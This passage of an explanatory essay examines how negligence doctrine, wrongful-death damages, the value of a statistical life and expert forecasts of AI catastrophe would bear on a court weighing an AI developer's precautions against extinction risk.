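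The Privy Council also did not have to decide how expensive a precaution must be, relative to the danger, to excuse not taking it. Its reasoning would count heavily against an AI developer that left a free safeguard switched off, because the developer could not excuse itself by showing that the risk was small. The reasoning gives much less guidance on whether a developer must adopt a safeguard that costs a billion dollars.

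The wharf's owners, however, had lost an earlier suit over the same fire because the judge found that nobody on the ship could have known the oil would burn. They could not easily argue otherwise. If the engineers should have foreseen a fire, so should the owners' own manager, who had restarted the welding, and at that time a plaintiff's own carelessness barred the whole claim in New South Wales. The finding on foreseeability thus depended partly on what each plaintiff could argue without defeating its own claim. An AI developer that has published evidence of a dangerous capability in its models, as Anthropic has of their skill at finding software vulnerabilities, would have difficulty arguing that misuse of that capability was unforeseeable.

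Later English courts have generally read *Bolton* as a case about balancing. In *Lewis*, a cricket ball hit a woman in the eye as she walked through Battersea Park in London. The trial judge awarded her about £16,900 and said that statistics on how many games took place did not really matter. The High Court reversed the decision. The park had at least ten million visits a year, and its chief officer, who had worked for the council since 1989, knew of no similar injury in the borough. Any passer-by could also see the match, so a warning sign would have added nothing. The High Court said *Bolton* requires a court to consider the chance of an accident, its potential seriousness and the measures available to avoid it, which are Hand's three factors.

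*Bolton* is also a weaker authority for ignoring small risks than its fame suggests. *Six and out?* (2003), an article in the *Journal of Legal History*, described it as still the only reported case in which a cricket club had escaped liability in such circumstances. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls repeatedly landed in the gardens beside another ground, and Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane considered the club negligent each time one did damage.

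### A spark from a gasoline drum

American courts have also refused to require that a disaster be likely in the everyday sense. In *Gulf Refining Co. v. Williams* (Mississippi Supreme Court, 1938), a farm worker was unscrewing the cap of a gasoline drum to refuel a tractor when a spark started a fire. The drum was nine years old, and repeated hammering had left the cap's threads broken and jagged. The distributors argued that such a fire was extraordinary, and some witnesses had never heard of one.

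The court separated two uses of the word "probable". A plaintiff must show that an alleged past event more likely than not happened. For a future danger, the plaintiff need only show "some real likelihood of some damage", weighty enough to make a reasonably prudent person act, even if the damage was less likely than not. The court upheld the worker's award.

On this reasoning, someone injured by an AI model would have to prove that the model posed a real danger when the developer released it, but not that disaster was the most likely outcome. The developer could not escape liability just by showing that no such disaster had happened before. But the Mississippi court still excluded "remote possibilities". Its facts also made the case easier than most AI cases. Everyone knew gasoline was dangerous, one of the distributors' employees had noticed the damaged cap, and the court said there would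 have been no liability if the drum had been in reasonably good repair.

The court added that sellers of inherently dangerous goods must take care in proportion to the danger. This requires stricter precautions as the potential harm gets worse, but it does not clearly lower the probability at which the law begins to require precautions. That threshold may decide a case about extinction risk.

### The collider suits in the United States

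A court could directly consider human extinction only before it happened, because nobody would be left to sue afterward. The closest precedents are the lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several US bodies in Hawaii in March 2008. They alleged that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth by producing a strangelet, a microscopic black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle that they feared would start a runaway reaction). They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them.

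In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii based its decision on the United States' limited funding of the Large Hadron Collider and lack of control over it. The United States had paid $531 million towards a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9%. It had a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council and no say in running the collider. The court held that this was not a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act, so it had no jurisdiction. Judge Helen Gillmor recognised that scientists disagreed about the collider's possible effects and that the debate concerned more than physicists. But Congress had not passed the Act to bring this debate into federal court, and she considered the political process the proper place for it.

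Wagner appealed, and lost for a different reason in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or threatened injury, a causal link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that the court's decision would help. The Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear was not an injury. He also failed the other two requirements, because the US government did not control the collider and an order against the government would not have affected its operation. CERN did control the collider, but was not a party because Wagner and Sancho had never properly served it with the complaint.

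The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts. Its remarks on causation and remedy are convincing on the facts, but its passage on speculative fear is only a few sentences long. The panel did not examine the physics or explain how likely a catastrophe must be before fear of it is no longer speculative.

According to Ashley Tan, an editor of the technology law review MTTLR, the government had also argued that Sancho had no injury personal to him, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. If courts accepted this, people could sue over a threat to their town but not over a threat to the whole world. The Ninth Circuit did not rely on this argument.

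Standing based on the probability of harm had become harder to establish shortly before Wagner lost. Mank (2010) discussed *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, a recent Supreme Court decision that he had earlier read as rejecting standing based on the statistical probability of harm. He preferred to ask whether the plaintiff faced a "realistic threat". He expected the decision to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, which had been relatively generous to plaintiffs who complained that an agency had skipped a required procedure, as Sancho and Wagner did. These limits apply to federal courts, but state courts, which hear most negligence claims, follow their own states' rules on who may sue.

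### The German decision

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN's collider, asked German courts to make the German government press CERN to run it at lower energies. She feared that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left. When she lost, she complained to the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, that the state had failed in its duty to protect her life.

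The court stated principles more favourable to her than anything in the American rulings. The greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, current scientific and technical knowledge must rule out that outcome for practical purposes. Where such harm is an intelligible possibility that scientists discuss, or at least cannot entirely exclude, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop doing so.

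Yet the court refused to hear her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. A challenger has to address the counterarguments and argue at an adequate technical level. Some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished and, by her own account, not yet worked out even in outline. The minority scientists said only that nobody had disproved their models, while the majority thought the models' assumptions were impossible. The government was responsible for assessing this dispute, and the courts could check its assessment but not replace it with their own.

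The court held that a challenger must explain how an alleged disaster could happen, however large it would be. Otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning. This requirement is a practical answer to Pascal's mugging. The news article *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) likewise reported the court's central objection as being that the woman could not explain coherently how the disaster she feared would happen.

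The ruling is the clearest support for a limit on the probability of harm that falls as severity rises. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, and the highest tolerable chance of killing one person were 1 in 1,000, the highest tolerable chance of killing eight billion would be 1 in 8 trillion. Unlike the Hand test, such a limit does not change with the cost of the precaution. The table applies each rule to a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction, again using Posner's figure for the loss.

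| Rule | Best support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lower limit | Lord Porter in the House of Lords | The defendant may ignore the danger if the limit is above 1 in 10 million |
| Limit that falls with severity | Bundesverfassungsgericht | Precautions are necessary unless science rules the danger out for practical purposes |
| Full balancing | Privy Council | A precaution that removes the danger is necessary if it costs less than $60 million |

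The German rule concerns what a state owes its citizens, so it would not directly decide whether a private company had been negligent. An American judge could still borrow its central idea, that the size of an alleged harm matters only if there is a credible mechanism by which it could happen.

Another German court, the higher administrative court in Münster, came closer to deciding whether the collider was safe. It ruled in October 2012, when the collider had already been running for years, and AFP covered the ruling in *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). The court relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reported that the court considered a hazard impossible according to the state of science.

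### Stopping something before it happens

Lawsuits are slow, so someone who fears an imminent catastrophe needs a preliminary injunction, which halts the defendant's conduct until the court decides the case. CERN planned to start the collider on September 10, 2008. Opponents including the biochemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the start. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court refused, although it had not yet decided whether the experiment violated the right to life. The Hawaii court ruled sixteen days after the planned start, and the Ninth Circuit ruled almost two years after it.

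Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Court rejected a looser standard that required only a possibility of irreparable harm. Extinction is irreparable, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of it is not a likelihood in the ordinary sense. A plaintiff would probably have to argue that exposure to the risk is itself the harm.

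Posner had earlier proposed a rule for injunctions much closer to Hand's. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), he wrote that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if:

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d

Here P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, not the chance of the disaster. Hₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses an injunction, and H_d is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants one. Suppose a plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning and an injunction would cost an AI developer $1 billion. If releasing the model before trial carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, and the court counted the harm to everyone, Hₚ would be $6 billion. The left side is then $0.6 billion and the right side $0.9 billion, so the court should refuse the injunction. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the left side rises to $6 billion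 and the court should grant it. If the loss were infinite, as Johnson considered, the court would have to grant an injunction to any plaintiff with any chance of winning.

### A suit to stop the release of an AI model

A plaintiff suing an American AI developer would avoid some of the problems in *Sancho*. The plaintiff could serve the company with a complaint, and the company would control whether the model was released, so a court order would directly affect the release. The developer could still argue that an order would do little good if a competitor were about to release a similar model.

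Expert opinion would also help the plaintiff more than it did in the collider litigation. Most physicists thought the collider could not destroy the Earth, whereas many AI researchers accept that advanced AI could cause human extinction. That makes it harder to dismiss the fear as one person's speculation, and published arguments that answer the main objections would help meet the German standard. But experts can believe that AI might eventually cause extinction without believing that a particular model could. A court would want evidence about the model at issue, such as its behavior in tests and how it could cause a catastrophe. A judge might also conclude, as Gillmor did, that elected officials should resolve the scientific dispute.

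Finding a legal basis for the suit could be harder than showing the danger. The environmental statute in *Sancho* covers federal actions, so it would not ordinarily reach a company releasing its own model. A negligence claim requires harm, and before release there may be none. A private person could also have trouble suing for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that everyone shares. The Privy Council restated the traditional rule that a private person can sue only over damage beyond what the rest of the public suffers, and extinction would affect everyone alike. An attorney general, who sues on the public's behalf, would not have to meet that requirement.

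## What loss would a court count if everyone might die?

In the Hand test, L is the harm a reasonable person would have foreseen before acting, not the damages a plaintiff can recover afterwards. A court that needed a figure for L might mistakenly look to damages first, because lawyers most often put a price on a death when they work out what the dead person's relatives can recover. But the rules on damages leave out a good deal of the harm, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to collect anything. If L meant recoverable damages, it would be zero for the worst outcome, and the test would never require a precaution against it.

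### Severity and damages

Section 3 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints, refers to the foreseeable severity of "any harm that may ensue" and does not mention compensation. Richard Posner read Hand's L, the size of the loss, the same way in *Brotherhood Shipping v. St. Paul Fire* (1993), in which a shipowner sued the city of Milwaukee after a ship collided with the slip where it was berthed. Besides the damage the owner was suing for, Posner counted the danger to human life and the chance that the ship might have sunk, which could have cost more than $5 million. *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?* (Cooter and Porat, 2000) quotes his passage on the size of the loss.

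In ordinary cases, the harm a court counts when setting the standard of care roughly matches the liability the injurer expects. *Misalignments in Tort Law* describes the standard position, in which a negligent injurer faces an expected liability equal to the foreseeable risk that the negligence created for others. In the case of extinction, a court could count eight billion deaths when setting the standard of care, but the developer would expect to pay nothing for them unless courts made up some of the difference through punitive damages after a smaller accident.

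### What wrongful-death law pays for

At common law, nobody could recover damages for a death. American states changed this by statute in the nineteenth century, and *Dollars and Death* (Eric Posner and Sunstein, 2004) describes the results. Wrongful-death statutes let dependents recover the support they have lost. Survival statutes let the victim's estate recover losses from before the death, such as medical bills. Most courts also award something for the victim's pain before dying and for the family's grief and lost companionship.

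Most states award no damages for the loss of life itself, which lawyers call hedonic loss. Posner and Sunstein found only five that do: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. In *Broome v. Antler's Hunting Club* (1979), a federal appeals court gave the usual reason, which is that only a living person can recover for losing life's pleasures. The case is included in the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic Damages*. Under that rule, damages for the painless death of someone with no income, spouse or dependents would in principle cover only the funeral.

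These rules also produce low damages for the death of a child. According to *Children, Wrongful Death, and Punitive Damages* (Lens, 2020), the basic measure is still what the child would have contributed to the household before adulthood, minus the cost of raising the child. Few children today earn more than they cost to raise. Most states now also allow damages for the lost relationship, though many cap them.

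These rules give strange results when many people die together. If damages cover lost support, a painless accident that kills a whole household can cost the defendant less than one that kills only the wage-earner. Extinction would leave no dependents or grieving relatives to compensate. Some states instead measure the loss to the victim's estate, which would produce a larger sum, but no heir would be alive to receive it.

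Pressman accepts in the *Hastings Law Journal* that leaving out hedonic loss may make sense if the purpose of tort law is to compensate, because nobody can compensate the dead. It makes much less sense if the law should also deter dangerous conduct, because people who risk killing others then pay too little in damages. Since courts judge breach by the risks foreseeable when the defendant acted, Pressman's reasoning favours counting the lost lives in L even where no plaintiff could recover for them.

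Measuring the loss by wrongful-death awards would not help an AI developer much. In a sample of American cases from 2001, Posner and Sunstein found a mean award of about $3.8 million and a median of $961,000. At that median, eight billion deaths would come to $7.7 quadrillion.

### The value of a statistical life

Regulators use a different figure, the value of a statistical life, which is based on the pay people demand for taking small risks of death and is not the price of any particular person. Richard Posner's starting figure of $5 million came from this kind of estimate, drawn from dangerous jobs. In an example from Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, workers each demand $600 to bear a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such workers would receive $6 million in total, and on average one would die, so the value of a statistical life is $6 million.

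The latest official US value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. It appears in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen since then because prices and incomes have risen.

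Agencies generally value a child's life the same as an adult's. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a policy of counting each child's life at twice an adult's, but it withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

No rule of negligence law requires a court to use these values. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that companies should use them when they decide how safe to make a product. He says companies may avoid doing so because courts are hostile towards those that analyse such risks, and he partly blames this hostility for General Motors' neglect of a faulty ignition switch. He proposes legal protection for the analyses. An AI developer that recorded a monetary value for human extinction could expect similar hostility from a jury, even if its value was higher than anyone else's.

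### From one life to eight billion

Eight billion lives at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion. That is about 190 times the $600 trillion Richard Posner used for the collider. It is also about a thousand years of world output, which is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year.

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, warn that the value of a statistical life may not add up sensibly across a population. If a government applies it to everyone in a country, the total can easily exceed the value of all the country's output for the next forty years. Nobody could ever pay that much, which suggests that something has gone wrong in the calculation.

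The value of a statistical life only reflects how people trade money against small risks of death. A person who would pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death would not pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, because hardly anyone has that much. Martin and Pindyck mention an estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues that people would pay $447,000 to avoid certain death "at gunpoint", though the same data gave a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million.

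This matters less for the Hand test, because the test multiplies L by the probability of the loss. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is the kind of risk that the wage studies measure. The expected loss is $14.20 for each of eight billion people, or $114 billion in total. Martin and Pindyck defend their own use of the value of a statistical life on similar grounds, since even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. The method fails when the probability is large. At a 10% chance of extinction, it would price the risk at $1.42 million a person, which is more than most people could raise by selling everything they own.

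Whatever the probability, the studies also don't measure how much worse it is when nobody survives, because people who die in ordinary accidents leave others behind. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a dead person's wealth still does some good because it passes to others. With typical values for life and for aversion to risk, a death is as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption. If the same formula covered the death of everyone, extinction would be no worse than everyone living on about an eighth of their present income, which few people would accept. The model was designed for pandemics that most people survive, so a court should not apply its results to extinction.

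Applying an American figure to the whole world is also questionable, because the value of a statistical life rises with wealth and most people are much poorer than Americans. Posner and Sunstein report that US regulators generally ignore deaths abroad. If a court counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, L would be about $4.8 quadrillion. Pressman would reject both this smaller figure and any discount for poverty. He argues that the law should convert lost happiness into money according to the wealth of the person who creates the risk, not that of the victim. A farmer's death would then count as much as an investor's if both lost the same amount of happiness.

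### Why catastrophes cannot be valued separately

Even a good estimate of the loss from AI would depend on what other disasters people face. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) explains the reasoning behind Martin and Pindyck's earlier paper on averting catastrophes. People judge each large threat against the background of the others. If a government removed the danger of catastrophic climate change, people would be somewhat more willing to live with the danger of an asteroid, so an asteroid defence would be worth less to them.

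Martin and Pindyck give an example with seven possible catastrophes. Each is worth the cost of preventing when considered alone, but only five are when all seven are considered together. Climate change is one of the two not worth preventing. It would do the most damage in the example, a permanent 20% fall in output, but it is relatively unlikely. Martin and Pindyck found no simple rule for choosing the right five, such as starting with the worst catastrophe.

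Their 2020 paper extends the result to disasters that kill people. Suppose people would give up 30% of their consumption to remove the threat of pandemics and 20% to remove the threat of economic collapse. For both together they would give up less than:

0.30 + 0.20 − (0.30 × 0.20) = 0.44, or 44%

A court can usually ignore these interactions. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects too small to affect the whole economy, such as a $60 million safety test. The interactions matter when the precaution would cost a noticeable share of world income, as a long halt to all frontier development might.

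### How much should society spend on AI risk?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated what such a share might be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and that it carries a single risk of killing everyone, which arrives after some years. Until then people can give up some consumption to make the risk smaller. They should keep spending until the last dollar brings only a dollar's worth of extra safety, which is the condition in Brown's model of negligence. Jones rearranges it as follows, where s is the share of GDP that people spend:

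s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

For a rough answer, Jones supposes that 1% more spending would lower the probability of extinction by 0.01%, so the effectiveness is 0.01. He assumes a risk of 1% and values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

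The full model lets the effectiveness of spending change as spending grows. Its main version assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, at most half of which money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in this version is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model ten million times with different inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and spending could remove anywhere from none to all of the risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, without counting future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

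In 33% of the runs, however, the right amount was zero. This happens when the first dollar of spending would save less than a dollar's worth of risk, or approximately when:

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake < 1

In the main version, the effectiveness is 0.5, there are ten years in which to spend, and the expected value of the lives that spending could save is 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and people should spend nothing. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and people should again spend nothing.

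The 65% is a share of the combinations Jones chose to simulate, not the probability that heavy spending is right. The result depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk from advanced AI, which nobody has measured. The model also concerns the world's total effort, so a plaintiff could not use it to show that a particular developer was negligent. But it does suggest that ordinary economics can justify expensive precautions.

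### People not yet born

Jones also tried including one future generation, as large as the present population. He valued each member's life at twice an average living adult's remaining years, because a newborn has more life ahead. This triples the loss. Optimal spending in the main version rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across the simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%. The share of runs in which people should spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

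Whether a court should count the lives of people who would never be born depends on a philosophical dispute. On the total view, a good life has value whenever someone lives it, so preventing it from starting is a loss. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, whom Jones cites, emphasise that trillions of people may one day live if humanity survives. On this view, the deaths of eight billion people would be a small part of the harm. Critics reply that the total view also seems to imply that a world with a vast number of barely tolerable lives is better than a smaller, happy one.

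The opposing, person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who are never conceived do not miss their lives, so extinction harms only those alive when it happens. But most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain only terrible suffering, even though the child would otherwise not exist. If future misery counts against creating someone, it is hard to explain why future happiness should not count in favour. Martin and Pindyck see no consensus on the value of having more or fewer people and leave the question open.

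Tort law is closer to the person-affecting view, because every claim belongs to someone who has suffered an injury. Wrongful-death statutes allow recovery for the death of a person who existed, and no one could recover for a generation that never began. It is less clear whose losses count when a court decides breach. A developer whose model released a lasting poison could foresee injuries to children born decades later, and a court could reasonably include those injuries in L. Extinction would prevent those children from existing, so a court that counted only injured people would include future generations in L only if humanity survived the catastrophe.

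The table shows how much these choices change the break-even reduction for the $60 million safety test.

| What the court counts | Loss | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive, at the "gunpoint" value | $3.6 quadrillion | 1 in 60 million |
| US residents, at $14.2 million each | $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 80 million |
| Everyone alive, at the median award of 2001 | $7.7 quadrillion | 1 in 130 million |
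| Everyone alive, at $14.2 million each | $114 quadrillion | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| The same, with Jones's one future generation | $341 quadrillion | 1 in 5.7 billion |
| All human life until the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable (Johnson) | $3.87 septillion | 1 in 65 quadrillion |

The losses in the first four rows differ by a factor of about thirty, which is small compared with the disagreement over the probability. L changes little if a court adds one future generation, but including all of them would make almost any conceivable safeguard compulsory and bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging. A court would probably count only people now alive, because tort law protects identifiable people and because their deaths already make L large enough to justify most effective precautions.

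### The developer's own share of the loss

Extinction would also kill the developer's staff and shareholders. Cooter and Porat examined whether a defendant's risk to itself should count in the Hand test. In one of their examples, John drives at 30 miles per hour with a broken seat belt and hits Tony's parked car. Slowing to 25 would have cost John 100 in lost time, but it would have reduced the expected harm to Tony's car by 75 and to John by another 75.

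Courts usually compare John's burden of 100 with the benefit of 75 to Tony, and find no negligence. Economists compare the burden with the combined benefit of 150 to both men, and conclude that John should have slowed down. Cooter and Porat recommend subtracting John's own benefit from his burden, which leaves a net burden of 25 against the benefit of 75 to Tony. They noted that a 1999 draft of the Restatement (Third) had begun to treat both risk to oneself and risk to others as relevant.

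In a collision between two similar cars, ignoring the driver's own risk can halve the apparent benefit of care. In an extinction, ignoring the developer's own risk makes almost no difference, because a developer's 5,000 employees would be less than one in a million of the people who died. A court could leave those employees out of L without changing any realistic verdict.

The developer's own risk is more relevant to the argument that people who would die in a catastrophe need no lawsuit to make them careful. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and its employees' lives are worth $14.2 million each. Its own loss from extinction would be about $1.07 trillion, so it would have a selfish reason to buy the $60 million test only if the test lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 18,000. If the loss includes the lives of everyone alive, the test is worth buying for a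 reduction of 1 in 1.9 billion, which is about 100,000 times smaller.

Competition weakens even this selfish reason. Jones told Gilson that each laboratory can conclude that it may be safer than its rivals, and that slowing down would not prevent a disaster because they would carry on. A developer that believes this may see racing ahead as self-protection.

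## Can a court put a probability on an AI catastrophe?

If a court counts only people now alive, plausible values for the loss differ by a factor of about thirty. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because experts disagree and partly because people use one phrase for several different probabilities.

### Which probability the test needs

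AI researchers usually use "p(doom)" to mean the chance that AI of any kind, built by anyone, causes a catastrophe within some number of years. The chance that one particular release causes one is smaller, because many companies will release many models. The reduction in that chance from one precaution is smaller still, and is the only one of these figures used in the marginal Hand test.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, and 1,000 releases share the risk equally. Each release then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. A safeguard that would prevent 1% of these catastrophes lowers that chance by about 1 in a million. A plaintiff who told the jury that P was 10% would be overstating it by a factor of about 100,000. In reality, the most capable models probably pose most of the risk, so the plaintiff would need evidence about the model at issue.

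To show which numbers matter, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer who faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety regimes. The table's last two columns follow from the example's costs and risks.

| Safety regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Added cost | Added saving in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
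| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step saves more than it costs, so the marginal Hand test requires the comprehensive regime. The answer would be the same if some unrelated danger added ten percentage points to every risk in the table, because the reductions would not change. But if every risk were a tenth of the stated figure, the last step would save only $80 million and cost $150 million, and the developer could reasonably stop at the advanced regime.

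### What experts believe

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he also called the risk from existing models "low". The two statements are consistent because he is worried about later systems that might improve themselves. In a suit over a model already on the market, the more relevant opinion would be "low", which is not a numerical probability.

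Other prominent figures have given similar estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. It adds that people in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Surveys cover more people and specify the outcome more carefully. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers change with apparently unimportant differences in wording, so the survey uses several wordings. The group also looked up demographic details of many nonrespondents to check whether the sample was representative. That check could reveal a skewed mix of backgrounds, but not whether worried researchers were more willing to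 answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares specialists' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who tried to change one another's minds. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe short of extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the superforecasters put it at 2.13%.

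The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither the worried group nor the sceptical one changed its views much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a survey of May and June 2026, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They considered two scenarios for 2030, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

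| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Above 10% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | Extinction or something similarly bad | About 5% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
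| Sceptical group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Median expert, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Median expert, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |

Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

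Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to measuring what precautions might achieve. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. Among the top five risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, 21.5%. If companies and governments adopted practical safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%.

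That comparison has the right form for the Hand test because it gives the probability both with and without precautions. But it covers a whole package of measures worldwide, and a plaintiff has to prove the effect of one measure at one company. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

### Are these numbers too unreliable?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think governments should give estimates of extinction risk no weight. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment, and they argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

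Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nobody has a set of similar cases for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but these give almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction itself, but a court could still use past cases for parts of the question, such as how often attackers get around a particular safeguard.

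A good theory can help estimate the probability of an event that has no precedent. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI catastrophe. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this bears on when such a system might arrive, not on whether anyone could control it.

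That leaves personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons, they found speculation that anyone could produce, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

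A court also can't pick out the best forecasters by their records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet their records would look almost identical, because the habit affects only 1 forecast in 100 and barely changes the score each time. Being 95% sure of telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. This is a serious problem for the Hand test, because with an extinction-scale loss the break-even reduction for most precautions is far below 1%.

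They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. They discuss reasons the estimates might be too low only in a footnote, where they explain that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their figures. That rule is defensible for legislation, but it does not show that the risk is low.

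One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which p(doom) does not measure. With climate change, economists can compare a policy with a world where nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable to sell them. This is a good reason to doubt that p(doom) could ever serve as the P in Hand's formula, even if everyone agreed on it.

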